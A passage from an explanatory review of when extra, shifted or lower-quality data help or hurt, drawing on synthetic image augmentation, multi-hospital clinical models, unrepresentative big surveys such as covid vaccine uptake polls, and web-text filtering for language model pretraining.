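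The formulas for averages cannot explain this result because they treat extra data only as more observations. Extra data also change how a neural network trains. Geiping and colleagues found that random augmentation kept the training steps varied until late in training. The resulting networks were also less sensitive to small changes in their weights, which often accompanies good performance on new data. Some of the benefit of auxiliary images may therefore come from making the training steps more varied, even if the images contain no information about the target.

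### Larger target sets and newer networks

A network with 120,000 parameters, trained from scratch on 30 to 100 photographs, is unrepresentative of most current image classifiers. Developers usually start from a network pretrained on millions of images, and large models may tolerate poor data better than small ones. Target sets this small are more realistic, since someone studying a rare disease or an unusual crop may have only a few dozen labelled images. Several studies from 2025 and 2026, mostly using synthetic images, test whether the rise and fall in usefulness also appears with more target data and newer methods.

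The clearest case is *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026), which tested thirty ratios of real to synthetic images for training a network to count branches. Real images alone gave an average error of 1.069 branches. Adding seven synthetic images per real one reduced the error to 0.988, and results were nearly as good up to 18 per real one. Beyond about 22, the network did worse than with real images alone. The optimum was broad, so the researchers conclude that the ratio does not need precise tuning.

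The effect of synthetic images also depends on what they change. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) added one to five altered versions of each real photograph. New backgrounds improved classification at every ratio. Small numbers of images with new colours or textures helped slightly, but accuracy declined as more were added. Unlike a new background, a new colour or texture changes the object itself and may remove something that identifies it.

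*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 synthetic scan slices to different numbers of real ones. A disease classifier trained on the synthetic slices and about 20,000 real ones matched a classifier trained on all 58,499 real slices. With only 500 real slices, the classifier did much worse, which the researchers attribute to the distribution shift between synthetic and real slices. But their baselines do not include a classifier trained on the same 500 real slices alone, so the synthetic slices may still have helped.

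Kua and Song (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, using four generators, four types of classifier and six datasets. Each generator learned only from the classifier's own training images, so its pictures added no information from other photographs. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 when the researchers added one generated image for each real one. The variational autoencoder makes blurry pictures, and the diffusion model makes realistic ones.

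| Real training images | Real images only | With autoencoder images | With diffusion images | With transformed real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 84.20% | 84.74% | 86.26% | 87.25% |
| 18,000 | 90.24% | 89.44% | 90.90% | 91.35% |
| 27,000 | 92.50% | 91.51% | 92.61% | 93.36% |
| 36,000 | 93.76% | 92.78% | 93.54% | 94.24% |
| 45,000 | 94.85% | 93.38% | 94.44% | 95.11% |

The autoencoder images helped only with the smallest training set, while the more realistic diffusion images helped with up to 27,000 real images. This fits the break-even rule, in which a larger shift becomes harmful at a smaller n. The diffusion model improved with more training images, but its pictures still became less useful to the classifier. Many of the differences are fractions of a percentage point, averaged over three runs, so the exact crossover points are uncertain.

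Classifiers that started with lower accuracy often gained much more from diffusion-generated images. On CIFAR-100, eight generated images per real one raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network, from 41.9% to 66.4%. The same images lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 76.7% to 76.3%.

ConvNeXt-V2 may have improved so much mainly because it needed longer training, rather than because variance fell. Kua and Song kept the number of passes through the training set fixed, so nine times as many images also meant nine times as many training steps. Across their experiments, transformed real images achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of steps. Separating the effect of the images from that of the extra training would require training the real-only classifier for just as long.

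## Evidence from hospitals and large surveys

In the image experiments, researchers chose how much the auxiliary data differed from the target data. With hospitals, they don't choose the difference or know its full size, so they have to train models with and without another hospital's records to see whether those records help. With surveys, even this check may be impossible, because there may be no target data.

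### Adding a second hospital

Shen and colleagues made this comparison for every pair of the twelve hospitals in their intensive-care study. They predicted deaths using logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability), gradient boosting, and an LSTM (a neural network that reads measurements in time order). They trained each model 25 times on different splits of the data, for a total of more than 28,000 models, and tested them on 400 patients from the target hospital.

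They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

With logistic regression, adding 1,500 patients from hospital 443 (the database identifies hospitals only by number) raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08. Adding patients from hospital 443 lowered the AUC at hospital 420 by 0.01.

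Training a model to predict deaths at hospital 73 on patients from hospital 199, instead of hospital 73's own patients, raised its AUC by 0.06. The same swap at hospital 338 lowered the AUC by 0.04. Only 1.9% of patients died at hospital 73, so its 1,500 training patients include about 28 deaths, compared with 75 to 150 at the other hospitals. A model trained on so few deaths has high variance, which probably explains why less relevant records worked better.

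The smaller changes in AUC are uncertain. If 30 of the 400 test patients died, an AUC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.045, so a change of 0.01 could easily be due to chance, even between models tested on the same patients.

### Choosing hospitals by similarity

There are 165 ways to choose three of the eleven other hospitals, so a hospital would not want to train a model on every combination. Shen and colleagues therefore looked for a score that could identify useful hospitals in advance. To score a candidate hospital, they trained a logistic regression to tell its patients from the target hospital's, using their measurements and whether they died. The score is the average probability, according to this classifier, that the candidate's patients came from the candidate. It is about 0.5 if the two hospitals' patients look alike and close to 1 if they are easy to tell apart. Ben-David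 and colleagues estimated the divergence in their error bound in a similar way.

Across all pairs of hospitals, the score correlated at −0.30 with the change in AUC from training on the candidate's patients instead of the target's own. Less similar hospitals therefore tended to be worse substitutes, but the score accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with the change in AUC.

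For hospital 199, Shen and colleagues used the score to choose three hospitals to add. They compared the result with adding the three least similar hospitals and with adding the same number of patients from a mixture of hospitals.

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own patients | 0.842 |
| Own patients plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Own patients plus a mixture of hospitals | 0.842 |
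| Own patients plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The paper's text mistakenly attributes both 0.855 and 0.826 to the "worst three" hospitals. The 0.855 belongs to the three most similar hospitals, which Shen and colleagues report as the best choice. The three enlarged training sets were the same size, so apart from chance, the gap of 0.029 between the best and the worst comes from differences in their patients.

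The three most similar hospitals were also the best choice for hospital 443, but the LSTM improved slightly there even with the three least similar ones. The LSTM is the most flexible of the three models, so it probably had more variance that extra data could reduce.

One reason for the weak correlation may be that the score mostly measures differences in inputs. Leaving out deaths only changed the correlation from −0.300 to −0.301. Logistic regression gives death a single coefficient, so it can detect that similar patients die more often at one hospital than at another, but not that low blood pressure predicts death at only one of them.

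*A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026), a study of dementia at ten research centres, found a similarly loose connection between how closely a centre matched another and how much it gained from other centres' data. The study compares models trained at one centre with a method that combines models from several. The combined method predicted better at six centres and about equally well or slightly worse at the other four. The researchers partly attribute this difference to whether a centre had a close match among the others. Yet of the centres whose similarity they quote, the one with the closest match gained little, and the most isolated was among the six that gained.

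The score can be estimated from a small sample. Shen and colleagues found that scores from 50 patients had a correlation of 0.955 with scores from 2,000, so hospitals could compare small samples before negotiating a full exchange of records. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) develops a way to calculate such a score without revealing patient data.

### When the model recognises the hospital

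AUC can rise even as predictions get worse for some patients. When Shen and colleagues added data from the three most similar hospitals to hospital 199's, accuracy for the racial group with the worst predictions fell from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised it from 58% to 83%. The groups were small, and Shen and colleagues think this explains the fall at hospital 199.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the worst-served group in much larger datasets. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with at least 100,000 images, and trained neural networks to predict nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. They tested both networks on new images from the two collections.

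The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images (those with and without the disease from each collection). Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, or 43%. This is surprising because the test also included images from the second collection, so adding it made the training data more like the target data. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

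Compton and colleagues' explanation is that the networks learn to recognise which collection an image came from and use that collection's disease rate as a clue. For example, 26% of images in the CheXpert collection show oedema (fluid in the lungs), and 1.2% in PadChest do. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is three times as common in patients with oedema as in those without. An X-ray with this shadow has a 51% chance of showing oedema if it comes from CheXpert, but only 4% if it comes from PadChest.

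A network that recognises the collection will therefore diagnose oedema in the first case and not in the second. This improves average accuracy across the two collections, but the network will miss many PadChest patients who have oedema. It could also misdiagnose patients at a third hospital, or at the same hospital if the disease rate changes.

Pooling data from different hospitals causes bias when the relation between input and output differs between them. For the average squared error, including the hospital's name as an input remedies this bias. Here a model can identify the hospital from the image, whether or not the analyst wants it to use that information. A network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from a square of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of an X-ray. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded enough information to identify the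 collection almost perfectly, even for collections they had not seen in training.

To test whether the networks used this information, Compton and colleagues checked which groups gained or lost accuracy. If a network relies on disease rates, its accuracy should rise for sick patients where the disease is common and for healthy patients where it is rare, and fall for everyone else. They found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell.

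Some of the harm may have a simpler cause. Adding a collection with few cases of a disease can make a network less likely to diagnose it in patients from every collection, which lowers accuracy for sick patients even if the network does not recognise which collection they came from. Consistent with this, worst-group accuracy tended to fall most when the added collection had a lower disease rate than the original. Lowering the cut-off for diagnosis might undo this part of the harm.

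Compton and colleagues also tried removing the clue by discarding healthy patients' images from the collection with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. In 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second collection had hurt, discarding images worked better than using all of them, and in 33 it also worked better than using one collection alone. But in 26 of the 61 settings where the second collection had helped, discarding images made the results worse, probably because less data remained.

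The effect also depended on the disease. Adding a second collection nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to see on an X-ray, so a network can improve its predictions more by using the disease rate.

### Which hospitals gain from sharing data

Other studies have found that sharing data helps nearly every hospital. *A Study in Transfer Learning* used 132,853 admissions to three hospitals to predict infection with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. It compared training on the target hospital's data, training on the other two hospitals' data, and training on all the data while fitting the model to the target hospital. The third approach consistently gave the best results, and the better of the other two varied by hospital.

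In *Exploring the limits of localization*, a more recent study that favours sharing data, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) predicted kidney injury after heart surgery. They trained models on 43,926 operations at 23 US hospitals and tested them on later patients. Models trained on the pooled data had an overall AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.770 for models trained on a single hospital's own patients. The local model was not the best at any hospital.

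Small hospitals gained the most, and the largest gained very little. Five hospitals had too few operations to train a model of their own, but the pooled model had an AUC above 0.80 at four of them. Cao and colleagues also varied the number of hospitals in the pool and found that four were enough for about half of the total improvement.

Studies of other tasks show the same dependence on size:

- *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* tests networks that measure the angle of the lower spine in medical images. At one hospital with few images, training on all hospitals' data reduced the average error from 11.1° to 5.2°. At a hospital with many images, the local model had an error of 5.9° and the pooled one 6.9°.
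- *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) covers critical care in three health systems and finds the clearest benefit from shared training when local data are limited.
- *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* reports no gain for two hospitals that pooled their intensive-care data. Their local models already had AUCs of 0.709 and 0.740, and the pooled model only matched them. At a third hospital it did slightly better than either local model, with an AUC of 0.711 instead of 0.697 or 0.705, but a model trained at that hospital reached 0.765.

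Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, measured how many local patients a hospital needs before outside data stop helping. They trained models for a university hospital in Dresden, Germany, on between 250 and 16,000 of its patients, with and without data from 55,832 intensive-care patients at a hospital in Boston.

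For predicting deaths, the Boston data stopped helping logistic regression once the training set included about 500 Dresden patients. That point came at about 1,250 Dresden patients for an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and at about 4,250 for XGBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees. We would expect this order from the break-even rule, since flexible models have more variance for auxiliary data to remove. Boston patients made up more than 90% of the pooled data at all three points, and giving them less weight might have kept their data useful at larger Dresden sample sizes.

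These break-even points seem to conflict with the results of Cao and colleagues. Their hospitals had an average of about 1,900 training operations each, yet none did best by training only on its own data. The shift between hospitals was probably smaller in their study. All the hospitals performed heart surgery and belonged to one US research network, and the most important predictor was a blood test that works the same way everywhere. Bohlen and colleagues combined data from two hospitals in different countries, and the auxiliary data came from only one of them.

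### Patients, treatment and record-keeping

Bohlen and colleagues also compared what the models had learned about each input. In both hospitals, the predicted risk of death was lowest at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute and rose on either side. But a lower oxygen content in the air that patients breathed went with a higher risk of death in the Boston data and a lower risk in the Dresden data.

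The likely cause is record-keeping. Dresden seems to have recorded ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, for patients who were not on a ventilator. A low value there often means the patient was well enough to breathe unaided. The average recorded value was 31% in Dresden and 55% in Boston, so comparing the inputs would have revealed a difference.

Such a comparison would have missed the problem with albumin, a protein in the blood. Its values were distributed similarly at both hospitals, but higher levels were associated with lower mortality in Boston and higher mortality in Dresden. The relation in Boston agrees with the medical literature. Bohlen and colleagues suspect an unidentified confounding factor in Dresden.

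How well a model transferred also depended on the outcome it predicted. Models trained in Boston to predict death had AUCs 0.06 to 0.10 lower in Dresden than in Boston. For models predicting stays of a week or longer, the drop was 0.15 to 0.20. Length of stay depends on local discharge policies as well as on illness, so the hospital in our running example, which predicts length of stay, may have a harder task than one predicting death.

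Comparisons like these cannot fully separate the causes of a shift, because patients, treatment and record-keeping all change together from one hospital to the next. If a model does worse in Dresden, the patients there may be different, they may receive different care, or the same care may be recorded differently. The remedy depends on the cause, since weighting can correct for a different mix of patients, but a difference in record-keeping requires recoding the data. Researchers could test one explanation at a time, for example by recording oxygen in the same way at both hospitals and retraining the models.

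These studies also don't show how much of each change came from bias and how much from variance. They report AUC or accuracy, which don't split into bias and variance the way squared error does. Adding a hospital changes both the number of patients and the mix, and only some of the experiments held the number constant. The participating hospitals are also not typical. In Cao and colleagues' training data, 98% of the operations were at academic hospitals, so the results may not apply to a small rural hospital.

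### Surveys without a random sample

A hospital can test a model on its own patients, but someone running an online survey may have answers only from people who chose to respond, and no random sample of everyone else. In that case, all the survey data are auxiliary, and the shift is the difference between the respondents' average answer and the population's.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this difference. Let f be the share of the population that responds, σ the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether they respond (1 if they do and 0 if not). Then:

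respondents' average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The difference equals the covariance between responding and the answer, divided by f. That covariance is ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, which are σ for the answers and √(f(1 − f)) for responding. Dividing by f gives the formula, which requires no assumptions about how people came to respond but does require accurate answers.

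A simple random sample of k people has an expected squared error of about σ²/k. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's formula gives the effective sample size:

k = f/((1 − f)ρ²)

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He used a large election survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that intention in the survey. If 1% of the roughly 230 million eligible voters respond, or 2.3 million people, the formula gives an effective sample size of (0.01/0.99)/0.005², or about 400.

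Even a correlation as small as −0.005 matters when the response rate is 1%. If half of all voters support Trump, this correlation means that 0.95% of his supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of other voters. The survey then puts his support at 47.5% instead of 50%. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, although the actual error is 2.5 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because a larger sample makes the analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

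The formula matches the limit on auxiliary data derived earlier for averages. With a shift Δ of 0.025 and a variance σ² of 0.25, unlimited auxiliary data are as useful as σ²/Δ² target examples, again about 400.

Whether more responses would help depends on who the additional respondents are. Suppose the response rate rises from 1% to 10%. If ρ stays at −0.005, the error falls from 2.5 points to 0.75. But if Trump supporters remain about 10% less likely to respond than others, the error stays at 2.5 points and ρ changes to about −0.017. Meng's formula holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will occur.

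An analyst also cannot estimate ρ from the survey itself, because everyone in the survey responded. Meng suggests using past cases in which the truth later became known. For example, the correlations from the 2016 election could provide a plausible range for the next election. This works only if the pattern of who responds stays similar.

### Surveys of vaccine uptake

Covid vaccination in the United States offered a rare chance to check large surveys, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses that states reported. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's figures for adults who had received at least one dose. The last column of the table gives σ²/Δ², calculated from the errors in May 2021.

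| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 (percentage points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 | 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 | 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per survey | 4.2 | 140 |

Harvard (2021) reported that by the end of May, the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%. The survey's margin of error was too small to see on Bradley and colleagues' graph. The Axios–Ipsos survey had much wider 95% confidence intervals, which contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 surveys.

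The CDC's figures were not exact because some states reported doses late, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming that the CDC's count was 5% too high or too low. The Facebook survey's error was still between 14 and 20 percentage points.

The surveys recruited people differently. Delphi–Facebook invited Facebook users through the site. The Census Bureau contacted households by text message or email, which was possible for about 81% of them. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

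The Facebook survey weighted its responses by age and sex but not by education or race. It underrepresented adults without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its estimate of vaccination was still more than ten points too high. Such weighting assumes that respondents have the same vaccination rate as other people of their age, sex, race and education. But people who answer government surveys may be more willing to be vaccinated than similar people who don't, and weighting by those characteristics would not correct for that.

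By the formula for the best weight, adding 250,000 Facebook responses to a random sample of 1,000 people would improve the estimate only as much as adding nine more randomly chosen people. Pooling all the responses with equal weight would give an estimate almost as wrong as the Facebook survey's own.

### Levels, rankings and changes

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which they had helped design. They agreed that it overestimated vaccination but said it was meant to detect trends and compare places. If a survey is 17 points too high in every state, the bias cancels when states are compared.

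They tested this by asking how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people on March 27, 2021, close to the survey's worst date, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. For ranking states, the survey's 250,000 weekly responses were therefore worth much less than a random sample of that size, but far more than the nine people in the table. The effective sample size depends on the question as well as the data.

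Bradley and colleagues also found that the survey's ranking of states moved closer to the CDC's, with the rank correlation rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May. But the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it also overstated how quickly uptake was rising.

The Facebook survey had even larger errors in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared its estimates with official vaccination records. After weighting, 74% of the survey's respondents had a college education, compared with 13% of adults in the census. Its estimates of the vaccination rate were 37 percentage points too high on average, and a typical week's 25,000 responses were only as accurate as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey designed to represent the whole population was 14 points too high, and its 2,700 responses were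 as accurate as a random sample of nine. As in the United States, the Facebook survey had a larger effective sample size for changes in the vaccination rate over time than for the rate itself.

A comparison with official records cannot show whether a survey's sample was unrepresentative or its respondents answered inaccurately. Meng's formula assumes accurate answers, so if some respondents falsely say they are vaccinated, the calculated ρ reflects both problems. Reinhart and Tibshirani make this objection to Bradley and colleagues' analysis. The distinction matters because a better sample would not stop people from misreporting.

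Errors were also common in Germany, where *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 surveys of adults aged 18 to 59 with official vaccination rates. The median error was 9.8 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 29 surveys, 24 of which gave estimates that were too high. Estimates would be too high if vaccinated people were more willing to take part, or if some respondents falsely claimed to be vaccinated. Checking respondents' answers against their vaccination records would help separate these two causes.

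## How strictly to filter data for large models

Developers of large AI models must choose how much web text to discard, because the web contains more than they can use. Their main source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The pages it collected before 2023 contain about 240 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many pages are repetitive, badly formatted or uninformative, so developers usually apply a filter that scores each document and keeps those above a cut-off. A stricter filter leaves less text, but that text is more relevant on average.

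In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from this text to predict the next token. Researchers judge the model by its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, or by its accuracy on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. A model with 7 billion parameters that processes 140 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10^21 operations.

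Limited compute changes the trade-off. A hospital that calculates an average can add outside records and still use all its own. But a fixed amount of compute can train a model on only a fixed number of tokens, so every poor document takes the place of a better one as long as unused better ones remain. When those run out, the developer can either repeat the good documents or start using worse ones.

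Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, point out that DCLM-Baseline, a strict and widely used filter, leaves only about 3.8 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would have to train on the filtered text more than five times.

### How repeated data loses its value

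*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this choice in models that match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web, the researchers kept the 10% whose captions best fitted the images, according to an existing model. They then measured average accuracy on 18 tasks, such as classifying photographs.

After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the filtered data gave an accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher than the unfiltered pool. The advantage then shrank, and beyond 450 million samples the unfiltered pool did better. By that point, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each pair in the unfiltered pool three or four times.

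Goyal and colleagues proposed a rule for how repetition reduces the value of data. With fresh data, the error after n samples is a·n^b + d, where d is the error that remains however long training lasts. The exponent b is negative, and the error falls faster when b is further from zero. They assume that b shrinks with each pass through the data:

b on pass k + 1 = b on the first pass × (1/2)^(k/τ)

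Here τ is the half-life, the number of repeats after which b has halved. When the researchers ranked the pool by a quality score, the fitted b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. If the half-life is four repeats, the best tenth has a b of −0.107 on its fourth pass and −0.09 on its fifth, when it becomes less useful than fresh data from the fourth-best tenth. In the experiments, the best tenth also fell behind after its fourth pass.

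For several equally large parts of the pool combined, the rule averages their values of b and multiplies the half-life by the number of parts. The researchers could therefore predict the best filter without training on every combination. For classifying ImageNet photographs, they predicted that the best filter would keep the top 10% for up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Training runs with 32 million and 640 million samples agreed with this pattern.

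The half-life grows with the pool because these models learn by comparing each image with the captions of other pairs, and a larger pool provides more new comparisons. Language models do not train this way, so the numbers don't apply to them. The experiments also leave open whether a looser filter can help when there is no need to repeat data.

### Filters aimed at a benchmark

A much larger study at Apple, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025), covered that question among others. The researchers trained more than 500 language models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. They developed benchmark-targeted ranking, a filter that selects documents resembling the questions in chosen benchmarks.

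The method first converts benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then ranks all the sampled documents by similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank across the questions. Finally, the researchers train a small classifier to recognise the top-scoring 10% of the sample and use it to rank the whole pool. They took the questions from the benchmarks' training sets and kept the test questions for evaluation.

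The experiments used two pools of web text that had already passed through basic filters. DCLM-RefinedWeb contains 24 trillion tokens, and Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion, including 1.9 trillion that a language model produced by rephrasing web pages. When the filter targeted the ten evaluation benchmarks, a model needed 2.1 times less compute than with DCLM-Baseline's filter to reach the same accuracy (1.8 times less in the first pool and 2.5 in the second). It needed 4.7 times less than with no further filtering.

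The gain depended on which tasks the filter targeted. The table shows average scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb.

| Filter | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Targeting the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Targeting the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |

In shorter runs, Mizrahi and colleagues also used the method to select web pages resembling reputable sources. Models trained on pages similar to arXiv papers averaged 52.6 on the ten benchmarks, and those trained on pages similar to Wikipedia averaged 55.9, compared with 56.0 for unfiltered text. Scientific papers are carefully written but not very relevant to questions about everyday situations, which make up part of these benchmarks.

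To find the best strictness, the researchers kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of each pool and fitted curves to the results. If C is the number of training operations, the best percentage to keep is about 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25 for Nemotron-CC and 6 × 10^(−3) × C^0.14 for DCLM-RefinedWeb. These formulas give:

| Training operations | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
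| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 7% | 5% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^23 (predicted) | 22% | 10% |

Of the four shares they tested, 3% was best at 10^20 operations. They predict that at 10^23 operations, which is beyond the range of their experiments, 30% will be best for Nemotron-CC and 10% for DCLM-RefinedWeb.

Repetition cannot explain this trend, because even the top 3% of the smaller pool contains 189 billion tokens and the longest run used 152 billion. Model size seems to matter more. The formulas assume that developers spend additional compute on both a larger model and more tokens. When the researchers kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer, the best filter loosened much more slowly, and keeping 30% of the data was never best below 10^24 operations.

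### Training with no filter

Mohri and colleagues asked which data would be best if compute were unlimited. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute.

| Filter | Rule | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
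| Stop words | At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | A classifier identifies the text as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | The three rules above and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

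They measured the average loss on three collections of mostly clean English text. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the first four filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change this. With 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than training on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached this point after fewer training steps. A model with a billion parameters trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss in the comparison. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but showed much the same trends.

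DCLM-Baseline's 14 million tokens may be too few to train any of these models, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than RefinedWeb had left. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

They also added two kinds of text that were much worse than ordinary web pages: random strings of letters, drawn from a list of 10,000 invented words, and additional web documents with their words shuffled. Both kinds harmed the smallest model. In a model with 330 million parameters, the random strings did little damage, and the shuffled documents reduced the loss after about 11 billion training tokens, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as normal text. With eight times as much, the loss had not yet fallen below that of the original sample after 100 billion tokens, but it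 was still improving.

Shuffled documents contain some information because words that belong together still appear together. A model can learn from "Paris of is France capital the" that Paris has something to do with France. Adding a small amount of random strings improved the results slightly, even though they teach the model nothing about English. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings helped because they made the model less likely to memorise its training text, or because their word lengths and spaces resembled those of real writing.

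### From a small sample to all of Common Crawl

A billion-parameter model trained on 670 million tokens is extremely short of data, which favours keeping everything. Mohri and colleagues also compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb on larger samples, of up to 10 billion tokens. With a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten passes through 10 billion. Unfiltered text therefore needed about 150 times as much training to overtake RefinedWeb when the sample was fifteen times as large. With 80 million parameters, it overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but not on the largest.

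Larger models need fewer passes, so the researchers could estimate how much compute would make unfiltered text the better choice for all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. They got about 10^30 operations whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data. By the formula for training compute, the first assumption corresponds to a model with about 17 trillion parameters that goes through Common Crawl about 42 times, and the second to a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

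The agreement between the two is less reassuring than it looks, because each line has only one point per model size, some of those points are extrapolations, and the largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than Common Crawl. The result also applies only to the choice between RefinedWeb and no filter. A lighter filter, such as one that removes only the random strings and garbled pages, might be better than either.

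If we extend the Apple study's formulas to the point where the best share to keep is 100%, we get about 4 × 10^25 operations for Nemotron-CC and roughly 10^30 for DCLM-RefinedWeb. The worst pages had already been removed from both pools, and Mizrahi and colleagues warn that the formula might not hold near 100%. But estimates for two pools of web text should not differ more than 10,000-fold if the formulas were reliable when extended this far.

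Current models use far less compute than 10^30 operations. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 5 × 10^26 for the largest pretraining runs, which is 2,000 times less, and a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The LessWrong post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives a speculative estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for one of the largest models of 2026, which is still about 770 times less than 10^30. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, developers will have good reason to keep filtering Common Crawl for years.

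### The case for strict filters

Developers who run out of filtered text can repeat it, and this works better than the experiments with images and captions might suggest. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared RefinedWeb text with DCLM-Baseline, which keeps about the best tenth of it. For the same total number of training tokens, ten passes through DCLM-Baseline gave better results on 22 tasks than one pass through RefinedWeb, across a wide range of compute budgets.

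The result depended on increasing weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so limits how closely the model fits individual documents. The table shows scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, all trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, including repeats.

| Passes through the data | Different tokens | Score with normal weight decay | Score with doubled weight decay |
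|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 0.489 | 0.523 |

With ten passes, doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of what repetition had cost.

These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, who trained for many passes on the larger dataset as well as the smaller one. Fang and colleagues stopped after one pass through the larger dataset, when the model could still have learned much more from it. They expect that if data were much scarcer than compute, a few passes through RefinedWeb text would work better than many passes through DCLM-Baseline text. Developers do not yet face such a shortage. A run of 15 trillion tokens, typical of large models in 2025, would need only about four passes through the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM-Baseline.

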